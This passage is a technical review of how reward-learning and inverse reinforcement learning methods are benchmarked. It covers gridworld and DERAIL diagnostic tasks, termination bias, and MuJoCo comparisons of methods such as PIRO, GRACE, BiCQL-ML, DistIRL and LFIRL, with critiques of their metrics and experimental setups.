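Experiments that vary one quantity at a time need many runs, and runs take the least compute on small discrete tasks. In an 8 by 8 gridworld with known dynamics, a computer can find the optimal policy for any reward almost instantly with value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. An evaluator can then calculate a learned reward's exact regret without training a policy. The averages in EPIC and STARC also become exact sums, which is why the STARC study could make so many comparisons.

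Small tasks don't test generalisation to unseen states if the learner stores one number per state, and they don't test exploration if it knows the dynamics. A good score on a grid therefore doesn't show that a neural network could learn the same reward from camera images or joint angles.

### Objectworld

In the simplest gridworlds, the reward is a weighted sum of features, which suits methods that assume this form. Levine and colleagues introduced Objectworld in their 2011 paper on nonlinear rewards. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a version in which objects with an inner and an outer colour lie on random cells. The features of a cell are its distances to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour, but only two outer colours, here called red and blue, affect the reward. The reward is 1 in cells within three cells of red and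 two of blue, −1 in other cells within three of red, and 0 elsewhere. The agent's action is random 30% of the time.

No weighted sum of these distances can give this reward. In a weighted sum, the effect of one feature never depends on another, but here coming close to blue raises the reward by 2 if red is near and doesn't change it otherwise.

Rusu and colleagues propose a reward that falls with the squared distance between a cell's features and a learned point. With ordinary distance, the reward is a sum of one term per feature. In hyperbolic space, which is curved, the effect of each feature depends on the others. They compared both versions with a linear reward and a neural network on a 32 by 32 grid with 50 objects, repeating each condition 16 times. The hyperbolic rewards had the lowest expected value difference, both in the training grid and in four grids with the objects moved. The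 neural network can also express such a reward, so its worse result may be due to too little data or training. They did not test Levine and colleagues' own method, a natural competitor.

Results on Objectworld from different papers aren't always comparable. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses a 10 by 10 version with several types of expert. One type likes cells whose nearest object is red and dislikes cells whose nearest object is blue. This reward is a weighted sum of the features, so a linear method can represent it exactly.

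### Testing whether a posterior is right

On random grids, researchers can also test whether a Bayesian method's credible intervals are calibrated. If they draw the true rewards from the method's prior and the expert follows the assumed noise model, a correct 90% interval contains the true reward 90% of the time.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on 100 random 8 by 8 grids. The learner saw five demonstrations of five steps each, which cover at most 25 of the 64 states. The researchers compared their method, QVIRL, with AVRIL, an earlier fast approximation. They used ValueWalk, a slow method that samples from the true posterior, as a reference. Returns are normalised so that a random policy gets 0 and the optimal policy 100.

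| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Difference from ValueWalk's predicted action probabilities | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
| True return, policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| True return, cautious policy | 75.8 | 66.9 | 36.7 |

The reference method helps explain the lost return. Even with the right posterior, the policy for the mean reward falls about 25 points short of the optimum, because the demonstrations don't contain enough information. QVIRL's approximation lowers the return by only about 5 more points. On a task without such a reference, an evaluator who saw a score of 70.8 could not tell whether to improve the algorithm or collect more demonstrations.

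AVRIL predicts the expert's actions almost as well as QVIRL does, yet a policy optimised for its mean reward performs worse than a random policy. Optimising instead for the average return over the worst 10% of plausible rewards raises the policy's return by 59 points. A Bayesian method's rollout score therefore depends heavily on how the evaluator turns the posterior into a policy.

Other recent papers judge the recovered rewards less precisely. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a 5 by 5 grid with two goals, one of which has a random reward, and maps the estimated mean and variance of the reward. Its method finds both goals and the variance, while Bayesian IRL misses the variance and wrongly gives high values to one corner. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies rewards that change over time on a 5 by 5 grid, as when an explorer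 becomes thirsty and heads for water. It describes its improvement over earlier methods as qualitative. Comparing maps by eye can be misleading because a shaped reward can look completely different from the true reward it is equivalent to. Calculating an exact distance between the estimated and true rewards would take little extra work with only 25 cells.

### Learning from demonstrators who each know one shortcut

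Poiani and colleagues showed that imperfect experts can narrow the set of feasible rewards, but assumed that the learner also sees an optimal expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. The learner knows only an upper limit ε on how far each demonstrator's return falls below the best possible. It keeps the rewards that satisfy all these limits, so each new demonstrator can only shrink the set.

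A single choice between two actions shows how this differs from maximum-entropy IRL. Suppose one demonstrator picks the right action 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01, while many others always pick the wrong action and have a limit of 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the limit of 1 excludes no rewards. The good demonstrator's limit excludes any reward that favours the wrong action by more than about 0.01, however many bad demonstrators there are. Maximum-entropy IRL fits one reward to everyone's choices, so enough bad demonstrators will make that reward favour the wrong action. Kim and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the algorithm treats demonstrators with looser limits as noisier.

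The researchers tested both methods on a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each of which can carry the agent from its entrance to another cell. In Case 1, the first demonstrator knows one portal, the next knows two, and so on up to an expert who knows all 20. In Case 2, each demonstrator knows a different single portal. Demonstrators ignore the portals they don't know. Each demonstrator provided 100 trajectories of 40 steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment on 20 random maps. The table gives the mean error of the recovered reward.

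| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 | Error with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, increasing knowledge | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Case 1, increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Case 2, one portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Case 2, one portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Case 2 is more interesting because no demonstrator is close to optimal. At each portal's entrance, 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignore the portal, so maximum-entropy IRL learns little from the one who uses it. The feasible-set method can treat the other 19 as mistaken and still learn from that demonstrator.

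However, like Lazzati and colleagues' compatibility score, the error measures a loss under the learned reward rather than regret. It measures how much the truly optimal policy loses, so a constant reward gets a perfect 0. In the two-state task, the optimal policy loses only about 0.7 under the flawed reward, while that reward's regret is 4.7.

Kim and colleagues' method is unlikely to return a constant reward, because it picks the feasible reward that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. But that reward could still rate a bad route as highly as the best one without raising the error. Exact regret would have shown whether this happened, and it would have been easy to calculate on a grid of only 400 cells. The maximum-entropy baseline also assumed the same fixed noise level for every demonstrator, and it might have performed better with a different level.

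### DERAIL: one task for each kind of failure

A single score on a large task doesn't show why a method failed. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces ten small tasks to diagnose such failures. Each task should test one ability or flaw (isolation) and be as simple as possible so that it runs quickly (parsimony), and together the tasks should test many different things (coverage).

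| Task | What the agent must do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Choose a sure route over a gamble | Random dynamics |
| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | Prolong the episode, or end it | Bias about episode length |
| NoisyObs | Reach the centre of a 5 by 5 grid while observing 20 irrelevant random numbers | Ignoring noise |
| Branching | Make ten correct choices in a row | Exploration |
| InitShift | Act well from a state the expert never visited | A changed starting state |
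| ProcGoal | Walk to a nearby goal on a large grid | Generalising to new positions |
| Parabola | Adjust its height to follow a random curve | Continuous actions |
| LargestSum | Say which half of 50 numbers has the larger sum | Many input dimensions |
| Sort | Swap four random numbers into order | Learning a general rule |

The last three tasks have continuous states, and Parabola also has continuous actions.

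Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm for 500,000 steps with 15 seeds, mostly with default settings. The score is the mean true return of the learned policy, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. DERAIL therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of the learned reward. It doesn't test demonstration efficiency either, because the algorithms received as many steps of expert data as training steps.

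In RiskyPath, the agent starts in s0. The safe action leads to s1 and from there to the goal, s2, which gives a reward of 1 per step. The risky action leads straight to s2 half the time and otherwise to s3, which gives −100 per step, and the agent can't leave s2 or s3. If we add up the reward of the agent's state at each of the five steps, the safe path has a return of 3. The risky action has a return of 4 if it leads to s2 and −400 if it leads to s3, so its expected return is −198.

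The 2008 version of maximum-entropy IRL gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(return), as if the expert could choose the outcome of a gamble. This makes the lucky gamble e (about 2.7) times as probable as the safe path, and the unlucky one practically impossible. As expected, this version scored poorly. The 2010 version, maximum *causal* entropy IRL, averages over the possible outcomes of each action and did well.

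In InitShift, the expert and the learner start at different points in a small tree. The expert starts at the root and always turns right twice to reach a reward of 2. The learner starts one step down on the left, where turning left gives 1 and turning right gives −1. The demonstrations contain no information about these two rewards, so a better algorithm for learning from demonstrations can't fix the problem. Algorithms that learned rewards for state-action pairs did worse than random, because the expert never turned left and the learned rewards favored turning right everywhere. Algorithms whose rewards depended only on the state scored close to random. Only preference learning succeeded, because it could compare trajectories from the learner's own starting point.

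### When the learner stops exploring

Preference learning did badly on Branching. Each episode has ten steps with two options each, and only the complete correct sequence earns a reward, so a random policy would succeed once in 1,024 episodes, or about 49 times in 50,000. But the preference learner trains its policy on the current reward estimate, so the policy doesn't stay random, and the comparisons come from that policy's trajectories. If the policy reaches a good new state, the reward network's output there is arbitrary and may be lower than for a familiar, mediocre state. The policy then learns to avoid the new state, and the judge never sees enough of it to correct the error.

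Results on NoisyObs support this explanation. Across 24 seeds on a 7 by 7 grid, the mean return was higher with 50 irrelevant inputs than with 5 or 500. Freire and colleagues suggest that some noise keeps the policy's behaviour varied, while too much makes the reward hard to learn.

They then tried three changes to preference learning. Taking a random action 10% of the time when collecting trajectories for comparison gave the most stable results, with returns similar to or higher than the original method's on every task. A bonus for visiting situations that rarely appeared in comparisons helped on Branching but did poorly on Parabola and ProcGoal, probably because the agent explored too much. Slowing the policy's training helped only modestly on Branching. The well-trained generators in McKinney and colleagues' 2023 study caused a similar shortage of informative comparisons.

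### Different code, different results

DERAIL includes three implementations of GAIL and two of AIRL. On Parabola, the AIRL code from the imitation library came close to the expert, while Fu's own code did worse than random. The Stable Baselines version of GAIL scored well below the other two on NoisyObs and LargestSum. With 15 seeds per version, such large gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

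Differences between implementations complicate any claim that one algorithm beats another. If a paper compares a new method with a single implementation of AIRL, the result may reflect programming choices that the AIRL paper doesn't mention.

Results differed most clearly on the EarlyTerm tasks, where the agent can alternate between two states for ten steps or leave early for a terminal state. Each step gives a reward of 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave. The GAIL versions from the imitation and Stable Baselines libraries matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while Fu's version did the opposite.

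### Termination bias

Many implementations give terminal states a value of zero, whatever the scale of the learned reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that an always-positive reward then favours long episodes, while an always-negative reward favours short ones.

GAIL's reward is often −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the data came from the expert. This reward can't fall below 0. Suppose that in EarlyTerm− the discriminator gives D = 0.5 in the first state, 0.9 for leaving from the second, as the expert does, and almost 0 for going back. The rewards are then about 0.7, 2.3 and 0. An agent that leaves at once gets 3.0, while one that goes back four times before leaving gets 5.8. The discriminator correctly gives going back a low D, but the reward can't go low enough to stop the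 agent. With log D as the reward, every step's reward is negative, so the bias reverses and favours shorter episodes.

A biased reward can look right if the task favours the same bias. A reward of 1 in every state contains no information from the demonstrations, yet it has zero regret on EarlyTerm+. A biased reward can also look right on walking tasks in which a fall ends the episode, because staying upright for longer usually raises the true return. A high score on these tasks may come partly from the implementation's bias rather than from what the algorithm learned about the expert's goal.

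One remedy is to learn a value for the end of the episode. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) treats an ended episode as if the agent stayed in an extra "absorbing" state forever. If r_a is the learned reward there, the return from the final step at time T is

r(s_T, a_T) + γr_a/(1 − γ).

Ending the episode can then be good or bad, depending on what the expert did. But the second term can be very large. With γ = 0.99, it is 99 times r_a. If a drone's episode ends both when it reaches the goal and when it crashes, both endings lead to the same absorbing state and add the same large term to the return. According to the 2020 paper on neutral rewards, the agent may then fail to distinguish them. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that the absorbing-state remedy turns a finite task into an infinite one and needs extra code around the environment.

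An evaluator can instead make all episodes the same length. Adding a constant to the reward then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it can't favor long or short episodes. Freire and colleagues released their tasks in the seals software package, which also contains fixed-length versions of common continuous tasks. In these versions, a robot that falls has to continue from where it landed, so the learned reward must give sensible values there too. Fixing the episode length keeps the bias out of the comparison, but the algorithm is still biased and may misbehave on a user's task that can end early.

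The preference-learning code had a different problem with early termination. It compared segments of equal length, which all have the same true reward in the EarlyTerm tasks. The comparisons therefore provided no training signal, and the reward network kept its random initial values. Some seeds matched the expert by luck, while others did no better than random.

### Do rankings carry over to continuous tasks?

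The limited evidence mostly suggests that the best method on grids is not also the best on robots. If it were, researchers could do most comparisons with few resources.

In DERAIL, behavioural cloning came close to the expert on NoisyObs and ProcGoal, which are discrete, but was close to random on Parabola and Sort, which have continuous states. It also matched the expert on LargestSum, which has continuous states too, so continuous states alone don't explain the difference. LargestSum lasts one step, so an early mistake can't lead the policy into unfamiliar states. Fu's implementation of AIRL did better than the imitation library's state-action version on ProcGoal but much worse on Parabola.

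In the QVIRL study, Bajgar and colleagues also compare QVIRL and AVRIL on larger tasks. QVIRL far outperformed AVRIL on the grids, and it needed fewer demonstrations on Lunar Lander and a highway-driving task, both of which have continuous states. But AVRIL, whose mean-reward policy was worse than random on the grids, matched the expert after 15 demonstrations on Lunar Lander and 3 on the highway task. On two Atari games, which are high-dimensional but not continuous control, the gap between the methods was large in Pong (19.7 against −5.2) and small in Space Invaders (701 against 658, with standard errors of about 40).

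The two methods mostly kept their order, but the size of the gap between them changed. AVRIL may have recovered partly because the tests measured different things. On the grids, the researchers computed a policy from AVRIL's learned reward, whereas AVRIL normally takes its policy from a Q-network that it trains alongside the reward. That Q-network can be good even when the reward is poor.

A proper test of whether rankings on small discrete tasks carry over to control benchmarks would run the same implementations of many methods on both and correlate their ranks. This would exclude some methods, such as the two maximum-entropy algorithms in DERAIL, which run only on small tasks with a complete list of states. For the others, the cause of a failure on a small task is a better guide to performance on control benchmarks than the rank. An algorithm that assumes experts can control random outcomes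 will make the same mistake on a robot with random dynamics, but a bias toward shorter or longer episodes will make no difference if every episode has the same length.

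## Comparisons on continuous control tasks

Recent tests of reward learning on continuous tasks mostly use simulated robots. In the most common tests, a robot has to move forward in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, HalfCheetah and Walker2d have two, Ant has four, and Humanoid is shaped like a person. The state contains positions, joint angles and velocities, and ranges from 11 numbers for Hopper to 376 for the standard Humanoid. The action sets the forces on the joints. The true reward increases with forward speed and decreases with large forces. Every robot except HalfCheetah also gets a bonus for each step it doesn't fall.

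Other tasks have a target, such as Reacher, the robot-arm task from the DARD experiments. AntMaze puts the four-legged robot in a maze. In the Adroit pen task, a simulated hand turns a pen to a given angle, and in Franka Kitchen, a robot arm operates objects such as a microwave and a kettle. The task in Push-T is to push a T-shaped block into position.

We can't compute exact regret on these tasks because we can't compute the best possible return. Papers instead compare a policy with an expert, which is either another trained policy or a person and may not be optimal. In one comparison below, the expert's mean return on Humanoid is 5,501 and the learner's is 5,955. Treating the expert as optimal would give the learner a regret of −454, but regret can't be negative.

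### Five recent comparisons

*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou et al., 2025) proposes PIRO, a version of maximum-likelihood IRL that limits how much the reward can change in one update. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm et al., 2026), a language model writes the reward as a Python function.

The other three methods learn the reward offline, from a fixed dataset. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) learns it together with a deliberately pessimistic Q-function. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces DistIRL, which learns a probability distribution over rewards for each state and action. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes LFIRL, which does not alternate between updating the reward and a policy, as is usually done.

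| Method | Continuous tasks | Data and runs | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIRO | Five MuJoCo robots, three AntMaze tasks, Adroit pen | One trajectory per task (ten for the pen); five runs | Policy: true return. Reward: visual comparison on a 7 by 7 grid |
| GRACE | Hopper, Walker, Ant, Humanoid | GAIL with 10 or 200 trajectories, AIRL with 200; five seeds | Policy: true return. Reward: telling expert states from others, on other tasks |
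| BiCQL-ML | HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant | One or ten trajectories; "42 random seeds" | New policy trained on the reward: true return |
| DistIRL | HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d | Ten trajectories in the main test; five seeds | Policy: true return. Reward: correlation of mean returns |
| LFIRL | Maze, Franka Kitchen, Adroit pen, Push-T | A fixed dataset | Reward: Pearson and Spearman correlation, trajectory classification. Also training time |

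The phrase may mean that Park ran each experiment once, with seed 42. That is a popular seed value, and 42 seeds would be far more than anyone else used.

### The same robot, different tests

Several of these papers use the same robots, but their results can't be compared directly. The table shows why, using behavioural cloning, which two of the papers ran on the same three robots. It gives the cloned policy's return, the expert's return and the ratio between them.

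| Robot | PIRO's test | DistIRL's test, random penalties | DistIRL's test, ordinary rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 221 of 12,266 (2%) | 2,828 of 3,540 (80%) | 623 of 12,175 (5%) |
| Hopper | 1,034 of 3,633 (28%) | 346 of 892 (39%) | 3,236 of 3,512 (92%) |
| Walker2d | 384 of 5,525 (7%) | 1,321 of 1,478 (89%) | 2,822 of 5,384 (52%) |

The demonstrations explain much of this. For the MuJoCo robots, Chen and colleagues sampled a single trajectory of 1,000 state-action pairs from experts that earlier IRL papers had used. The DistIRL test with ordinary rewards used a version of the public D4RL data that mixes expert trajectories with those of a mediocre policy.

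The DistIRL researchers also ran a test in which they added random penalties to the true reward and trained their own experts. HalfCheetah, for example, has a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step when it runs faster than a set speed. The experts learned to be cautious because they maximised a measure that emphasises their worst returns rather than the average. DistIRL's policy for Walker2d had a higher average return than its expert (1,526 against 1,478), but this doesn't show that the policy is better on the measure the expert maximised.

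The simulator can differ too. Sapora and colleagues ran the MuJoCo tasks in Brax, a faster physics engine. For reference, they trained a policy on the true reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which got a return of 2,212 on Hopper. One version of GRACE got 2,143, which is 97% of that reference but only 59% of the Hopper expert's return in the PIRO experiments. GRACE's policies were trained with the same algorithm and settings as the reference, so comparing them helps separate errors in the reward from failures of training.

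GRACE's learned reward functions take only the state as input, while the other methods normally use the state and the action. A state-only reward can't directly penalize large forces the way the true reward does. But it is less able to encode a preference for copying the expert's actions, so a slightly lower return on the original task may be acceptable.

### One trajectory or two hundred

The best method can depend on the number of demonstrations. To test imitation with very little data, the PIRO paper gives each method one trajectory on every task except the pen task. The table shows the mean true return over five runs for four of the 13 methods it compares.

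| Task | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 991 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 281 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 4,158 | 73 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 14 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 1,299 | 2,251 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| AntMaze, small | 35.6 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 25.7 |
| AntMaze, medium | 26.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
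| AntMaze, large | 11.5 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Adroit pen | 1,063 | −9 | −594 | −251 | 254 |

PIRO had the highest return on every task except Hopper, where GAIL did best. Its lead over ML-IRL, the maximum-likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues, was only 1% to 18% on the five MuJoCo robots. The difference between the two methods was much clearer in the mazes and on the pen task, although PIRO got only about a third of the expert's return in the medium maze and a quarter on the pen task.

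GAIL and AIRL probably failed on Ant, even though their scores look like partial success. The task gives 1 point for each step the robot stays healthy, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a robot that stands still scores about 1,000. Three other methods in the comparison also scored between 920 and 980. They may have learned to stay on their feet without learning to walk.

AIRL does far better in the GRACE experiments, with 200 trajectories. Its return on Hopper is 2,028, or 92% of the reference, compared with less than 1% of the expert's return in the PIRO experiments. The simulator, code and demonstrations all differ, so we can't attribute the whole change to the amount of data. The GAIL results are clearer evidence of the effect of data, because Sapora and colleagues ran GAIL with both 10 and 200 trajectories, with all other conditions equal.

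| Task | PPO on true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 10 | GAIL, 200 | AIRL, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

On Walker, GAIL's score rises from 790 with 10 trajectories to 1,982 with 200. If the paper had reported only GAIL with 10 trajectories, GRACE would have looked much better on all four robots. Compared with GAIL with 200, GRACE scores slightly higher on Hopper and Walker, though these differences may be within the variation between seeds. Its lead is somewhat larger on Ant, but it scores clearly lower on Humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suggest that the language model struggles with the long lists of numbers that describe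 Humanoid's state.

They also write that GRACE matches or beats the baselines on all tasks with less training data. The Humanoid results contradict the first part of this claim. The second part can't be checked from the table of MuJoCo results, which gives the number of trajectories only for GAIL and AIRL. The best evidence that GRACE needs little data comes from BabyAI, a set of discrete grid tasks, where it used 8 expert trajectories per task and GAIL used 2,000.

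Park varies the number of trajectories given to every method. With one trajectory, BiCQL-ML did best on three of the four robots, and ValueDICE, an earlier imitation method, was slightly ahead on HalfCheetah. With ten, all the methods improved and ValueDICE narrowed the gap on several robots. Park reports these results only as learning curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. He took the demonstrations from the GAIL experiments, where a trajectory had about 50 state-action pairs. If he kept that format, one trajectory in his test has about a twentieth as much data as one of PIRO's.

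Extra data also changes the result for DistIRL. On HalfCheetah with ordinary rewards, DistIRL had a return of 7,779 and an offline version of ML-IRL had 11,231. But offline ML-IRL also learns from additional non-expert data, which it needs for its model of the dynamics. With the same amount of data, DistIRL's return rose to 11,239.

### What the language model may already know

GRACE starts with a set of expert trajectories and a set of random ones. The language model proposes reward functions that should give high values to the expert's states and low values to the others. The algorithm scores each function with AIRL's classification objective, keeps the best ones and gives the model examples of states on which they fail, so that it can correct the code. It then trains a policy on the best function, adds the policy's trajectories to the negative examples, and repeats the search. On the MuJoCo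 tasks it does this ten times. The model also writes code that summarises each state variable, for example by its mean and spread, because it can't usefully process thousands of raw numbers.

The reward functions of Hopper and Ant have been public for years, so the training data of the language model in GRACE may include them. Sapora and colleagues did not give the model a description of the environment, but it might still identify a well-known robot from the data it was given. GRACE would then partly be reproducing a memorised reward rather than inferring it from the demonstrations, a problem that neural-network rewards don't have.

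The language model may have already seen the public BabyAI levels, so the GRACE paper adds three new ones. GRACE matched or beat PPO trained on the true reward on 14 of the 17 public levels. On the new levels, both methods failed completely on one and succeeded 9% of the time on another. On the third, where the agent must open the door that matches a key, GRACE succeeded 35% of the time and PPO 79%. This could mean that GRACE depends on familiar tasks, or that the new levels are hard to describe in code. A MuJoCo robot with a newly invented reward would be a good test, since the language model could not have seen that reward before.

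### Which policy earned the return

Chen and colleagues present PIRO's returns under the heading of reward recovery as well as imitation. But the same table includes behavioural cloning, which doesn't learn a reward, so the returns can only compare policies. PIRO's policy is a generator policy, like AIRL's, so its return doesn't show whether a new policy could learn from the final reward.

GRACE comes closer to testing the reward, because PPO trains on a function that people can read and reuse. However, the function can change between the ten training rounds. If the policy carries over between rounds, its return also reflects earlier versions of the function.

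BiCQL-ML provides the most direct test of the three. It doesn't train a policy while it learns the reward, so Park trained a new one on the finished reward with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. SAC trains in the simulator, while behavioural cloning learns only from the recorded data, so BiCQL-ML's advantage over behavioural cloning may come partly from the simulator training. None of the baselines learned a reward, so the experiment can't show that BiCQL-ML's rewards are more accurate than those of other reward-learning methods.

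There is also a reason to want a test outside the original environment. BiCQL-ML alternates between two steps. It first fits a Q-function to the current reward, with a penalty that lowers Q for actions missing from the data. It then fits the reward to

Q(s,a) − γV(s′), where V(s′) = log Σₐ′ exp(Q(s′,a′)).

Without the penalty, and with perfect fits, the second step would simply return the reward that the first step started with, and the algorithm would learn nothing. What it learns about the expert therefore has to come through the penalty, which is proportional to

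log Σₐ′ exp(Q(s,a′)) − Q(s,a).

This is the negative log-probability of the recorded action a under a policy proportional to exp(Q). Reducing it makes the recorded actions more probable, as behavioural cloning does. The learned reward may therefore mostly encourage the agent to copy the expert, as the reward log π does. Training a new policy in the same environment would not reveal this.

### Scores for the reward itself

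The DistIRL paper reports a correlation of 0.92 between estimated and true mean returns and concludes that the learned reward is an accurate proxy for the true one. It reports this correlation alongside a comparison of return distributions on HalfCheetah, which uses 200 trajectories collected from the learned policies. These policies behave much like the expert, so the correlation provides little evidence about how the learned reward scores a robot that has fallen over or never learned to run.

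Returns can also be highly correlated even when the learned reward has a serious error. In the two-state task, returns under the flawed and true rewards have a correlation of 0.82 across the three policies used earlier to test ranking accuracy. In their conclusion, the DistIRL researchers claim more cautiously that the method finds a reward distribution compatible with the demonstrations and the method's assumptions, not a unique true reward.

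LFIRL's scores compare reward values rather than returns, which is difficult because of how the method derives rewards. Chen and colleagues first train a diffusion policy, which generates actions by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To do this, the policy must learn the direction in which to change an action to make it more like the expert's. For a maximum-entropy expert with a uniform reference policy, this direction is proportional to the gradient of Q with respect to the action. LFIRL therefore fits a Q-function whose gradients match those of the diffusion policy, estimates V from it, and computes the reward as Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)].

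A gradient with respect to the action can't determine the level of Q in each state. We can add any function c(s) to both Q and V without changing the gradients, and the reward then changes by c(s) − γE[c(s′)], which is potential shaping averaged over the next state. LFIRL estimates c(s) in a separate stage, and the Pearson and Spearman correlations between its learned reward and the true reward depend on that estimate, even though c(s) doesn't change which policy is best in that environment. The paper reports that LFIRL matches or surpasses the best existing methods in reward recovery, but EPIC or STARC would be a fairer test.

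GRACE's score for reward accuracy is more lenient. A reward gets a perfect score if it gives every expert state a higher value than every negative state. GRACE achieved this on unseen trajectories from BabyAI and a set of smartphone tasks. The order of states within each group doesn't affect the score, even though an agent needs a reward that shows which of two failures is closer to success. Sapora and colleagues found that a correct reward sometimes trained agents badly for this reason, and they then prompted the language model to make the reward rise steadily along the expert's trajectories.

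PIRO directly compares its learned reward with a true reward only on a 7 by 7 grid, where the true reward is minus the distance to the goal. The map of the learned reward closely resembles that of the true reward. Because the learned reward depends only on the state, most shaping is ruled out, so the visual comparison is more meaningful than usual. However, the grid is small, and the paper makes no such comparison for the robots.

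### Stability, practice and computing time

PIRO's main theoretical claim concerns stability. If an update to the reward parameters θ is too large, it can lower ℓ(θ), the log-likelihood that maximum-likelihood IRL tries to raise. Chen and colleagues prove that

ℓ(θ_new) ≥ ℓ_old(θ_new) − C × ε,

where ℓ_old is an approximation that keeps the old policy, and ε is the largest change in the reward for any state and action. Both sides are equal if θ doesn't change. So if the algorithm chooses the θ_new that makes the right-hand side as large as possible, ℓ can't go down. The proof assumes a finite number of actions and an exactly optimal policy at every step.

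The constant C is far too large to use. In CartPole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, it is about 111,000 for a discount of 0.9, so the algorithm can hardly change the reward. PIRO replaces C with a coefficient that it adjusts during training, but this gives up the theoretical guarantee. The coefficient stayed between 0.001 and 10 in the CartPole test, and the final return was 314, compared with 19 when using C, with which the agent barely learned.

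It is also unclear how much the penalty for changing the reward contributes to PIRO's results. The settings listed for all nine tasks use one gradient step on the reward per iteration. The penalty is zero when that step begins because the old and new rewards are identical. Chen and colleagues note that, with one policy step and one reward step per iteration, removing the penalty reduces PIRO to ML-IRL's general procedure. Running PIRO with and without the penalty on the same robots would show whether the penalty explains its lead over ML-IRL.

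The evidence for PIRO's stability and sample efficiency comes from learning curves, and the paper doesn't quantify either property. PIRO's curves are generally smoother than its competitors', with some fluctuation in the mazes, and it usually needs no more environment steps than they do. DAC (Discriminator-Actor-Critic) learned faster on HalfCheetah but finished lower, at 9,645. A simple measure of sample efficiency would be the number of steps until the policy reaches 90% of the expert's return. Park defines this measure for BiCQL-ML but doesn't tabulate it.

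| Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| GAIL (in PIRO's tests) | 3–14 seconds per iteration |
| ML-IRL (in PIRO's tests) | 93–166 seconds per iteration |
| PIRO | 96–178 seconds per iteration |
| GRACE | About 2,000 calls to a language model per MuJoCo task, plus policy training |
| LFIRL | A half to a third of the fastest baselines' training time in most settings |

These figures are hard to compare. An iteration may involve different amounts of work in different methods, so the first three don't show how long each method takes to reach a given return. LFIRL saves time by never training a policy with reinforcement learning, but anyone who uses its reward to train a new agent has to do that training afterwards.

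### PIRO's wind test

Chen and colleagues also tested whether PIRO's reward still works when the dynamics change. They learned a reward in Lunar Lander without wind, then used it to train a policy with random wind added. The paper shows image sequences in which most landings succeed and a few fail.

This is the right kind of experiment, because the policy has to learn from the reward under new dynamics. But the paper gives no success rate or return, and it lacks comparisons with the policy from the calm environment and with a policy trained on the true reward. If the policy from the calm environment can already land in the wind, the test is too easy to show that the reward transfers. If a policy trained on the true reward also fails sometimes, the failures may be due to the wind rather than the learned reward.

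### Who ran the comparisons

In all five papers, the people who proposed the method also ran the comparison and chose its competitors. The results may still be right, but researchers usually know how to get good results from their own method and have less reason to spend time on the others. Chen and colleagues kept the original settings for PIRO's competitors, except for batch size and training steps, which they made equal across methods. Each method therefore gets the same amount of training, but a method may do badly with a batch size its other settings weren't meant for. They couldn't run three of the methods on some tasks because of conflicts between software versions.

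In an ablation study, the DistIRL paper uses variants of its own code to stand in for Bayesian IRL and another competitor. This isolates the effect of each design choice but doesn't show how well the original implementations would have done. In the test with random penalties, offline ML-IRL used a dynamics model trained on data from the ordinary task. The paper acknowledges that this mismatch explains offline ML-IRL's poor result, 826 on HalfCheetah against DistIRL's 3,469.

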